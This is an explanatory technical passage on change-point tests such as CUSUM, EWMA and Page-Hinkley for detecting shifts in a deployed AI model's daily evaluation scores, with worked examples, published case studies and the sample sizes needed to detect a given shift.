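# Change-point tests for detecting shifts in a deployed AI model's behaviour

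## What is being watched, and what counts as a shift?

A change-point test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether the process behind a series of measurements has changed, and if so, when. Engineers first used such tests in the 1950s to detect factory machines going out of adjustment, and climate scientists use them to find breaks in temperature records. Anyone with access to a deployed AI model, through an app or a programming interface (API), can produce a series of measurements by giving it the same exam every night and recording the score. If some recent scores are low after a few months, the model may have changed, or the low scores may be due to chance.

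### From answers to a metric series

Before any test can run, each exchange with the model has to become a number. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes an interaction at time t as X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t): the prompt, the response, and any feedback that came back from the user or from a software tool. A scoring rule reduces X_t to a single number, Z_t. Xie then defines an alarm time on the scores alone:

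τ = the first t at which W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b

Here W_t is a detection statistic that summarises the scores up to time t, and b is the alarm threshold. In the simplest version, the scores follow one probability distribution, F_0, until an unknown time κ, and another, F_1, afterwards. Whoever runs the test picks b so that alarms are rare while F_0 holds. Different choices of W_t give different tests; CUSUM, the best known, uses a running sum.

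Xie proposes no universal score, and people use several in practice. For coding tasks, Z_t is usually 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, and the daily average is a pass rate. A refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Where there is no answer key, a second model can grade each answer, say from 1 to 10, to give a judge score. Answer length is another measure, and it needs no grading. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by comparing batches of generated text on features such as sentiment and range of vocabulary. A metric series is the results of one evaluation of one deployed model, logged in time order.

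A metric series can show only shifts that change its score. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a hosted model's moral judgments in June and August under the same model name. One component of the measured bias had halved while a closely related one had not changed, so a single overall average could have hidden the shift.

### Where a change can come from

An announced version change is the easy case. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the release of the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. A developer who moves a product to one of them knows the date of the switch in advance and only has to measure its effect.

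Other changes happen while the model's name stays the same. Many providers offer an alias, a name that points to whichever version they currently recommend. OpenAI repointed its alias chat-latest on 24 June 2026 and again on 6 August. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how DeepSeek has kept the name deepseek-chat available since May 2024 while the model behind it advanced through several versions. The paper uses the term "silent update" only for a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not publicly disclose. By that definition, repointing an alias is not silent if the provider records it in a public changelog, though it will be just as surprising to a customer who never reads the changelog.

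The usual protection is a pinned snapshot, a version that the provider names by date and promises not to alter. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model developers in their sample offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names with the Claude 4.6 generation, but in *Model IDs and versioning* it promises not to alter the versions with dateless names either.

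Pinning a model does not pin the serving software around it, which routes requests, screens them for safety and selects the words of the answer. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and says they are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to act differently. The effects can be larger, as when three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images and told customers that some uses might improve, but kept the model's name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues built a method for detecting changes behind an API, described in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). They do not try to separate such causes,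 because any systematic difference can break an application or spoil a replication.

The success rate can also shift because users ask for different things, even if the model and its software stay the same. Suppose a model solves 70% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. If 60% of requests are easy, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58%. If the easy share falls to 40%, the rate drops to 52%. A fixed set of test questions removes this effect, but it doesn't measure what users currently experience.

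### Steps, drifts and cycles

A step, or break, is an abrupt and lasting change in the level of a metric series. Drift is a gradual change in level, with no single date at which it happened. A cycle is a rise and fall that repeats with a fixed period, such as a day, a week or a year. (Papers on language models often call any change over time "drift", sudden ones included, which blurs the distinction that matters most here.) These are two weeks of invented daily pass rates, in per cent, with all chance variation taken out:

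| Pattern | Days 1 to 7 | Days 8 to 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 58, 58, 58, 58, 58, 58, 58 | 51, 51, 51, 51, 51, 51, 51 |
| Drift | 58, 57.5, 57, 56.5, 56, 55.5, 55 | 54.5, 54, 53.5, 53, 52.5, 52, 51.5 |
| Cycle | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 53, 53 | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60, 53, 53 |

The cycle averages 58 in both weeks, so its underlying level is constant, but comparing only day 5 with day 6 would show a fall of seven points. The pattern is easy to see in clean numbers like these, but real test results are far noisier.

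### Fifty tasks a day

Suppose a team gives a deployed model 50 coding tasks every day, and the model passes 29 of them on average, or 58%. The baseline is the average and spread of these daily results over a period when the team assumes the model has not changed.

The spread follows from the number of tasks. A single task scores 1 with probability 0.58 and 0 with probability 0.42, and the variance of such a score is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436. Averaging 50 independent tasks divides the variance by 50, and the square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between one day's pass rate and the true one:

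√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) ≈ 0.07

That is about 7 percentage points. An unchanged model will score between 51% and 65% on roughly two days in three. The formula assumes that every task has the same chance of success. If the same 50 tasks return each day, and the model nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others, its scores will vary less than the formula predicts.

A crude alarm for the team would go off on any day with 21 passes or fewer, which is more than two standard errors below the baseline. If the model hasn't changed, the alarm is false. This happens with probability 0.0164 each day, so the average time to false alarm (which statisticians call the in-control average run length) is 1/0.0164, or about 61 days. If the true pass rate then steps down to 51%, the daily chance of an alarm rises to about 0.13, and the average detection delay, the time from a real change to the alarm,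 is about eight days. A stricter rule of 18 passes or fewer would give a false alarm only about once in 700 days, but it would take about six weeks to detect the same step. Every test involves this trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. Better tests improve it by pooling evidence from many days, whereas the crude alarm uses only one day's result at a time.

These figures treat each day as independent of the one before. Many real series have autocorrelation: results close in time resemble each other more than results far apart. If the correlation between neighbouring days is 0.5, a day 10 points below the baseline tends to be followed by one 5 points below. An overloaded server that takes three days to fix could cause this kind of correlation. Three bad days in a row are then weaker evidence of a lasting change than they would be if the days were independent.

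The team's alarm is a simple sequential test. The team updates it with each new result, and it rings as soon as the evidence passes a threshold. With an offline test, the team waits for a finished record and searches all of it for a change and its date. Results from both sides of a suspected change make the date easier to find, but the answer comes too late to give a warning that night.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

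The best-known early study of shifts in a deployed language model, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared only two snapshots, from March and June 2023, of each of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On a test of recognising prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that an automatic judge accepted without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

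Chen and colleagues also measured how much of this sort of difference chance could produce. They gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, and 2.8% of answers differed between the two runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers differed.

The behaviour had shifted, but GPT-4 had not necessarily become less able. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. It added 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this change in guessing looked like a loss of ability. In a revised version from October 2023, Chen and colleagues tested primes and composites together, and GPT-4's accuracy still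 fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites may explain some of the remaining disagreement, because the newsletter had left out numbers with small factors, which are easy to recognise as composite.

GPT-4's pass rate on the programming problems fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because it had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which led the judge to reject the whole answer. Once Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A critic's recount in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, gives the same result in whole problems, 26 of 50 against 35 of 50. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the 18-point gain is slightly under two standard errors and could be luck. The fall in the unstripped answers is about five of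 its own standard errors. The data firmly establish only the change of format, which was a real failure for a developer whose product ran GPT-4's code unedited, whatever had happened to the model's skill.

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of its flaws. He also suggested that the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

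The design also tested on only two dates, a weakness that better test questions would not have fixed. A fall in the pass rate from 58% in March to 51% in June could be a single break on any day in between. It could equally be a steady decline of less than a tenth of a point a day, or a cycle that happened to be at its high point on the first date and its low point on the second. Chen and colleagues knew there were two distinct versions because OpenAI had named them, and could not have inferred this from the scores alone.

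Later comparisons also tested a model at only two points, so they cannot show whether its behaviour changed suddenly or gradually. In a study published in 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name that the provider could point at updated versions. According to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that ChatGPT judged scientific hypotheses correctly 76.5% of the time in 2024 and 80% in 2025.

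Tu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatLog*, put the same 1,000 questions to the alias gpt-3.5-turbo three times a day from 5 March 2023 and scored the answers by their overlap in wording with reference answers. One of the scores averaged 0.282 until 23 March, about 0.296 from 24 March to 27 June, and 0.246 from 28 June to early October. The two changes were 17 and 142 standard errors. When Tu and colleagues split each of the later two periods in half, the halves differed by about one standard error or less. The score therefore rose in one step and fell in another, with little change after each, but two tests, one in early March and one in July, would have shown only a single decline.

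## How does CUSUM detect a shift?

A model whose success rate falls from 58% to 51% will seldom have a day bad enough to set off a single-day alarm, but it will have slightly bad days more often. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up these small shortfalls until the total is too large to attribute to chance. E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, proposed it in 1954 for factory inspection. Many inspectors then used Walter Shewhart's control charts, invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, to check each measurement on its own. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), Page wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well. Later proofs showed that CUSUM was the best possible scheme in a certain sense.

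### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the team from the running example wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 58% to 51%. A day with 24 passes out of 50 is about 2.5 times as probable at 51% as at 58%. A day with 31 passes is only about a third as probable. The natural logarithm of this ratio is called the log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ_t = log [ f_1(Z_t) / f_0(Z_t) ]

Here Z_t is the result on day t, f_0(Z_t) is its probability if the model has not changed, and f_1(Z_t) is its probability after the change. A positive ℓ_t is evidence for a change, and a negative ℓ_t is evidence against one. If the results on different days are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the logarithms add.

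If the team knew that a change could only have come straight after day j, it would add up ℓ from day j + 1 to today and look at the total. It doesn't know the date, so CUSUM uses whichever date gives the largest total:

S_t = the maximum, over j from 0 to t, of (ℓ_{j+1} + … + ℓ_t)

The choice j = t means that no change has happened yet. The sum is then empty and equals zero, so S_t is never negative.

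This looks like a calculation that grows longer every day, but there is a shortcut. Today's result adds the same ℓ_t to the total for every earlier date, so the date that was best yesterday is still the best of the earlier dates, and its total is now S_{t−1} + ℓ_t. The only other candidate is j = t, with a total of zero. Therefore

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t), starting from S_0 = 0

The test raises an alarm on the first day that S_t reaches a threshold. The team needs to store only one number from one day to the next.

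The reset at zero lets the test catch a change at an unknown date. While the model is unchanged, ℓ_t is negative on average, about −0.5 a day when testing for a fall from 58% to 51%. After 200 unchanged days, a plain sum with no reset would be near −100. After the fall it would rise by about 0.5 a day, and would need another 200 days to get back to zero. The reset stops old evidence that the model was fine from building up and hiding a later change. It also gives a rough date for the change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, estimates the start as the day after S_t was last zero.

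### The allowance and the threshold

Daily pass rates based on 50 tasks are close to normally distributed, and for normal data the recursion becomes simpler. Let z_t be the day's shortfall in standard errors:

z_t = (58 − the day's pass rate) / 7

An unchanged model gives z_t an average of 0. After a fall of δ standard errors the average is δ, and the spread stays at 1. The log-likelihood ratio of two normal distributions with the same spread is

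ℓ_t = z_t²/2 − (z_t − δ)²/2 = δ(z_t − δ/2)

Dividing everything by δ gives the form that most textbooks print:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

The allowance k is the amount subtracted from each day's shortfall, and it should be half the size of the fall that the team most wants to detect. Both k and the threshold h are measured in standard errors. A 7-point fall is one standard error, so k = 0.5, and only days with a pass rate below 54.5% increase the sum. Bourazas explains that without an allowance, the sum of an unchanged model's deviations wanders further and further from zero. After 100 days its typical distance from zero would be 10 standard errors, so crossing a threshold of 5 would be weak evidence of a shift.

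This version detects only falls. To detect improvements as well, the team runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

### The pass/fail form

The team can also skip the normal approximation and score each task directly. A failure is more likely at a 51% pass rate than at 58%, so it adds to the sum, and a pass subtracts from it:

- each failed task adds log(0.49/0.42) = 0.154
- each passed task adds log(0.51/0.58) = −0.129

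Statisticians call this a Bernoulli CUSUM. Hospitals use it to monitor surgeons, with complications in place of failed tasks, and *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the same weights in general form. Over a day of 50 tasks they come to

ℓ_t = 50 × 0.154 − 0.283 × (number of passes)

which is zero at about 27.26 passes. The break-even point in the normal form is 54.5% of 50, or 27.25 passes, so the two versions nearly coincide. The pass/fail form has the advantage when there are few tasks a day or when the pass rate is close to 0% or 100%, because the normal approximation is then poor. It can also update after every task, without waiting for the end of the day. Bourazas adds one caution: a sum of counts moves in jumps, so the team can't set the average time to false alarm to any value it likes, only to certain ones.

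### Ten days by hand

In these invented results, the true pass rate is 58% on days 1 to 4 and 51% from day 5. The baseline is 29 passes a day, with a standard error of 3.5 passes, so each day adds (29 − passes)/3.5 − 0.5 to the normal form of the CUSUM.

| Day | Passes | Day's contribution | S_t, normal form | S_t, pass/fail form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | −1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
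| 3 | 30 | −0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 27 | +0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 24 | +0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 28 | −0.21 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 23 | +1.21 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 8 | 26 | +0.36 | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| 9 | 25 | +0.64 | 3.00 | 2.98 |
| 10 | 27 | +0.07 | 3.07 | 3.05 |

With a threshold of h = 5, the alarm has not gone off yet. If the model then passes 24 tasks on day 11 and 23 on day 12, the normal form reaches 4.00 and then 5.21, and the alarm goes off on the eighth day after the change. The single-day alarm in the previous section would not have gone off, because it needed a day with 21 passes or fewer. S_t was last zero on day 3, so the estimated start of the change is day 4, one day before the actual start.

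### How often it is wrong and how long it takes

Page measured a scheme by its average time to false alarm and by its average delay when the change is there from the start. Both depend on h, and David Siegmund's approximation of 1985 gives them without any simulation. For the one-sided test, the average time to false alarm is

[exp(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1] / (2k²)

The formula is exact for a sum that moves continuously, drifts downward at rate k, cannot go below zero, and stops when it reaches a barrier. A daily sum moves in jumps, so the 1.166 corrects for how far it usually lands past the threshold, or would land below zero without the reset.

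With k = 0.5 and h = 5, 2k(h + 1.166) equals 6.166, and its exponential is about 476.3. Siegmund's formula then gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 days. This is slightly too high. At h = 5.071, the formula gives 1,008 days, while a table of computed values that Bourazas reproduces gives an average of 1,000. The true figure for h = 5 is about 930 days, or two and a half years.

The same formula gives the detection delay. A fall of δ standard errors raises each day's contribution by δ, which has the same effect as replacing k with k − δ. For a 7-point fall, k − δ = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the formula becomes

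[exp(−6.166) + 6.166 − 1] / 0.5 ≈ 10.3 days

For a 4-point fall, δ is 4/7, or about 0.57, so k − δ is −0.07 and the average time to an alarm is about 29 days. The sum gains only 0.07 a day on average, so most of its climb to the threshold comes from random daily variation.

Changing h while keeping k = 0.5 shows the trade between false alarms and delay:

| Threshold h | Average time to false alarm | Delay, 7-point fall | Delay, 4-point fall |
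|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 days | 6 days | 14 days |
| 4 | 338 days | 8 days | 21 days |
| 5 | 938 days | 10 days | 29 days |
| 6 | 2,573 days | 12 days | 38 days |

Raising h by one multiplies the time to false alarm by nearly three but adds only two days to the delay in detecting a 7-point fall. This is a much better trade-off than with the single-day alarm, where making false alarms about eleven times rarer made the delay about five times longer.

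The choice of k has a fairly small effect on the delay. If the team cares most about a 4-point fall, it should set k to half of 0.57, or about 0.29. It must then raise h to about 7.7 to keep false alarms at about one in 930 days. The delay for a 4-point fall drops from 29 days to about 25, and the delay for a 7-point fall rises from about 10 days to about 11. A team that doesn't know what size of fall to expect can therefore tune for a fairly small one without adding much delay for larger ones, though there are more careful ways to handle an unknown size.

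Watching for improvements as well as falls doubles the false-alarm rate, because the rates of the two one-sided sums add. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the pair gives a false alarm about every 465 days, compared with 930 for a single sum. Raising h to about 5.7 brings the interval back to 930 days, but the team then waits about a day and a half longer to detect a 7-point fall.

All these figures depend on the baseline being exactly right, the days being independent and the spread staying the same, and they can be badly off when any of these conditions fails. Bourazas shows that a larger spread sets off the test even if the average hasn't moved. Suppose the team cuts its nightly exam to a quarter of its size, which doubles the standard error to 14 points, but keeps dividing by 7. By the same formula, the average time to a false alarm falls from about 930 days to about 27.

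### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

No test has the shortest delay for every possible date of change (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024, *Beyond boundaries*). For example, a test with a very low threshold in its first week and a very high one afterwards would beat CUSUM if the change came on day 2, but would have a much longer delay if it came on day 300. Anyone who calls a test optimal must therefore first say how they weigh the possible dates of change against each other.

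Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, judged a test by its worst-case delay, which is the longest average delay over every date at which the change could come and every run of results that could have come before it. Among tests whose average time to false alarm is at least γ, the best is the one with the shortest worst-case delay. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that arrives when S_t is zero, because the sum can't start any further from the threshold. The delays in the table above are therefore worst-case delays. If a few unlucky days have already raised the sum when the change arrives, the alarm will go off sooner.

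Lorden's proof builds CUSUM from an older test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s. The one-sided form of Wald's test adds up ℓ_t from a fixed starting day and stops when the total reaches log γ. If the model never changes, the chance that the total ever reaches log γ is at most 1/γ. The combined test starts a new copy of Wald's test every day and raises an alarm as soon as any copy stops. Lorden showed that its average time to false alarm is at least γ, and that its average delay is no longer than that of a single copy started on the day of the change. This combined test is CUSUM, because S_t is the largest total among the copies, or zero if all the totals are negative.

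After the change, each copy gains on average

I = the mean of ℓ_t under f_1

per day. This is the information per observation, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for normal data it is δ²/2. A copy therefore needs about (log γ)/I days to reach its threshold. The harder half of the proof shows that no other test can do better than this in the long run: as γ grows without limit, the ratio of any test's worst-case delay to (log γ)/I cannot settle below 1. CUSUM achieves that ratio, so it is asymptotically optimal.

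Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is optimal for every average time to false alarm γ, not only asymptotically for very large γ. If the threshold gives an average of exactly γ, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of any test whose average is at least γ.

Both theorems assume that the results are independent, that they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it, and that the change is sudden and lasting. Lorden also extended his result to changes of unknown size. In the running example, the team would have to know that the pass rate will fall to 51%, and not to 54% or 45%, for CUSUM to be exactly optimal. A drift that lowers the rate over two months violates the assumption of a sudden change, although CUSUM will usually sound an alarm at some point during the decline.

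Among all charts with the same time to false alarm, CUSUM with k = δ/2 has the shortest delay in the worst case, but not for every date of change. Teachers often leave out this limit. Bourazas, for example, writes that CUSUM has the shortest delay. The rival Shiryaev–Roberts test adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible dates of change, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. The Shiryaev–Roberts recursion is R_t = (1 + R_{t−1}) × f_1(Z_t)/f_0(Z_t). Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a numerical comparison from 2009 in which CUSUM had the shorter delay for early changes and Shiryaev–Roberts for late ones.

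Veeravalli and Banerjee call it somewhat pessimistic to minimise the worst case, as Lorden's criterion does. They describe a later finding that this criterion is the right one when an opponent sees all the results and picks the worst moment for the change. If the opponent knows how the test performs but can't see the results, a milder criterion is enough, and CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under that one too.

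### Why the simple delay formula gives 42 days

The formula (log γ)/I is easy to compute but too rough for planning. For γ = 930 and a 4-point fall, log γ is 6.84 and I is 0.57²/2, or about 0.163, so the formula gives 42 days. Siegmund's approximation gave 25 days for a CUSUM tuned to the same fall with the same false-alarm rate.

Most of the gap comes from the threshold. Setting it at log γ guarantees an average time to false alarm of at least γ, but this bound is very loose here. By Siegmund's formula, a test for a 4-point fall with that threshold would give a false alarm about once every 11,000 days (30 years). The team asked for only 930 days, so the threshold is higher than it needs to be, which lengthens the delay the simple formula gives. The two answers approach each other slowly as γ grows. For one false alarm in a million days, the simple formula gives a detection delay of 85 days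 and Siegmund's gives 67.

The formula is still useful for comparisons, but the delay it gives shouldn't be used in a plan as a number of days. Delay grows only with the logarithm of the time to false alarm, and smaller changes give less information, in proportion to the square of their size.

### Shewhart charts, weighted averages and Page-Hinkley

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single result crosses a limit, traditionally three standard errors from the baseline. The crude alarm in the previous section was a Shewhart chart with a looser limit. At one false alarm in 930 days, and assuming normally distributed results, a Shewhart chart takes about 52 days to detect a 7-point fall and about 160 days to detect a 4-point fall. CUSUM with k = 0.5 takes about 10 days and 29 days respectively.

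The single-day limit detects large falls faster than CUSUM. If the pass rate drops by 28 points, the limit catches the drop in little more than a day on average, while CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes about two days. Bourazas explains this by treating the Shewhart chart as a special case of CUSUM, with the allowance set at three standard errors and the threshold at zero. The best allowance is half the target shift, so a three-standard-error limit is ideal for a shift of six standard errors, or about 42 points in the running example. Many people run both charts together.

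A single demonstration of CUSUM's advantage can mislead. Bourazas simulates ten samples from an unchanged process and ten more after a small shift. The Shewhart chart misses the shift, while CUSUM signals on the third sample after it. But the later samples happened to be unusually high, and Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of about 22 samples for those settings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated a clinic that collects 100 abdominal CT images a day. The share of images unlike the model's training data was at most 1% in the first month and between 3% and 5% in the second. CUSUM flagged the shift after two days. The three-sigma limit flagged day 34, a few days into the second month, so CUSUM was only slightly faster. The two methods differed more afterwards, when most days fell back inside the three-sigma limits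 but the CUSUM signal kept moving further out.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, pools several days by giving recent ones more weight:

E_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1}

With λ = 0.1, today's result has a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. An alarm set at 4.5 points below the baseline falsely signals a fall roughly once in 1,000 days and catches a 7-point fall in about 10 days, so this method performs about as well as CUSUM. Some people prefer it because E_t is also a readable estimate of the current level. Its weakness is that it has no reset. If the average is 1.6 points above the baseline when the fall begins, which is within its normal random variation, the alarm comes about two days later than if the average had been at the baseline.

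The Page-Hinkley test, popular in software for streaming data, looks different from CUSUM. It keeps a plain running sum with no reset, m_t = (z_1 − k) + … + (z_t − k), and also stores the lowest value that the sum has reached so far, counting the zero it started from. The alarm goes off when

m_t − (the lowest value so far) > h

In the ten days above, the running sum was lowest on day 3, at −1.50, and was 1.57 on day 10. The difference, 3.07, equals the CUSUM value because subtracting the lowest value gives the largest total since any starting date, which is how CUSUM was defined. Veeravalli and Banerjee derive CUSUM from the running sum minus its minimum. The two tests are the same when the baseline is fixed. Many software versions, however, measure each result against the average of everything seen so far, and that average starts to move towards the new level as soon as the model changes.

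### The first trials on medical AI

Medical imaging researchers adopted CUSUM for AI models fairly early, because hospitals already used control charts and regulators wanted a way to monitor devices after approval. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024), a study involving researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, tested CUSUM on both simulated and real data. The researchers first simulated a performance metric whose average changed suddenly on a chosen day, and measured how quickly CUSUM detected the change and how often it gave a false alarm beforehand. They then took real mammograms from a collection at Emory University, applied a noise-removing filter to the images from a set date onwards, and tracked a cancer-detection program's specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). With suitable parameters,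 CUSUM detected relatively small changes quickly and with few false alarms.

These changes were steps, the kind Page designed the test to detect, although the paper calls them "drift". The researchers also knew the date and cause of each one. The study is best read as a check that the textbook theory applies to a classifier's scores, and is now mainly of historical interest.

The group then built a tool that calculates the parameters from an acceptable false-alarm rate and reports the expected delay in detecting a given change. In July 2026 it published a journal article (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*. The FDA lists proactive monitoring of data drift and model performance among its research projects.

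Others have applied the test to different quantities. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked sensitivity, the share of cancers that a program finds, and simulated changes in sensitivity for particular groups of patients. CUSUM raised few false alarms and detected the changes after short delays. On one chart the statistic returned to within its limits but later fell sharply and did not recover, so a team that stopped monitoring after the first recovery would have missed the lasting loss. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes a study of COVID-19 detection from audio recordings. The study ran CUSUM on a statistical measure of how far each new batch of recordings differed from earlier ones, so it did not have to wait for diagnoses. An alarm on this measure shows that the inputs have changed,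 but the program's accuracy may not have.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study run on a computer, adjusts CUSUM for changes in the mix of cases. For each scan, it estimates how likely the AI is to report a finding, given facts such as the patient's age and sex. CUSUM then adds up the evidence that the actual outputs depart from those estimates. The study used CUSUM to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive output. Because the adjustment gives every scan its own baseline probability, the standard formulas for setting the threshold no longer apply.

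## How large must a shift be to show in daily test results?

The number of tasks in the daily test, and how much their results vary by chance, limit how small a shift any change-point test can detect. CUSUM combines evidence from many days efficiently, but it is still subject to this limit. A team can estimate the limit before the first run.

### From a budget to a smallest detectable shift

Suppose the team knows the date on which the model may have changed, for example from a changelog, and has such a long baseline that its error is negligible. The team declares a change if the pass rate since that date is more than 1.96 standard errors from the baseline, which happens by chance 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of catching a real change. For that, the new level has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the limit. With n results since the change and a baseline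 pass rate p,

smallest detectable shift = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the running example, p = 0.58 and n grows by 50 a day:

| Results gathered over | Number of results | Standard error | Smallest detectable fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 7.0 points | about 20 points |
| 1 week | 350 | 2.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 1.3 points | 3.6 points |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this sort of calculation into language-model testing from other experimental sciences. His version includes the noise in both models being compared. If the team's baseline is only as long as the period after the change, every figure in the last column grows by a factor of √2, and the weekly figure becomes 10.4 points. Because the smallest detectable shift shrinks only with the square root of the number of results, detecting a one-point fall takes about 19,000 results,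 or more than a year of testing at 50 tasks a day.

The formula treats pass rates as normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on this approximation are usually much too small for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. The error is small at a 58% pass rate, where the exact binomial probabilities give a 77% chance of catching a 20-point fall in one day. The approximation is much less accurate for a model that passes 98% of its tasks.

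### The same tasks every night

As noted earlier, the binomial formula overstates the noise when the same 50 tasks return every night and some are harder than others. If task i passes with its own probability p_i, the variance of the nightly pass rate is

(1/n²) × the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)

The average of p_i(1 − p_i) equals the binomial variance p(1 − p) minus the variance of the p_i across tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the average "prediction noise" and the variance across tasks "data noise". Data noise comes from the choice of tasks, so it doesn't vary from night to night if the tasks stay the same.

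Suppose the model always passes 24 of the team's tasks, always fails 16 and passes each of the other 10 half the time. It still averages 29 passes, but only those 10 tasks add noise. The standard error is √(10 × 0.25)/50, or 3.2 points instead of 7. The smallest detectable fall shrinks to about 9 points with a day's results, 3.3 with a week's and 1.6 with a month's.

On real tests, the binomial formula often overstates how much scores vary between runs of the same problems. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems five times each. On average, a model got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, and the binomial interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for a fixed set. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 computer-use tasks five times. It fully completed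 42 tasks every time, two in four of the five runs, and six never. The five overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, while the binomial formula gives 4.7. The gap was smaller for the coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which attempted 128 fixed tasks four times per session. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the formula gives 1.75.

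CUSUM detects a fall much sooner with the correct noise estimate. If the true nightly noise is 3.2 points and the score falls by 7 points, a team that still uses a noise estimate of 7 will wait about 11 days on average for an alarm. With an estimate of 3.2, and the allowance and threshold reset to keep the same false-alarm rate, the average wait is about three days.

To estimate the noise, the team needs the result of each task, not just the nightly totals. In a simulation by Wang with 100 tasks and five runs, noise estimates based on the five totals were about 500 times as variable as those based on individual results. Setting the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero does not remove the noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks and still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8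 points at temperature zero.

The extra precision applies only to the tasks in the set. The US standards agency NIST and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) both distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general. For accuracy on similar questions, the binomial interval from Zhou and colleagues' repeated runs was about half as wide as it should have been. A team that only wants to know whether the model has changed can use the smaller error for the fixed benchmark, but it needs the larger error for similar questions to say that the model has become worse at coding.

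### Related tasks and repeated runs

A team might prefer to draw new tasks every night, perhaps because it fears that the provider will train on a fixed set. It then has to accept at least the binomial noise, and more if the tasks come in related groups that tend to succeed or fail together. For groups of m tasks whose results have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

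1 + (m − 1)ρ

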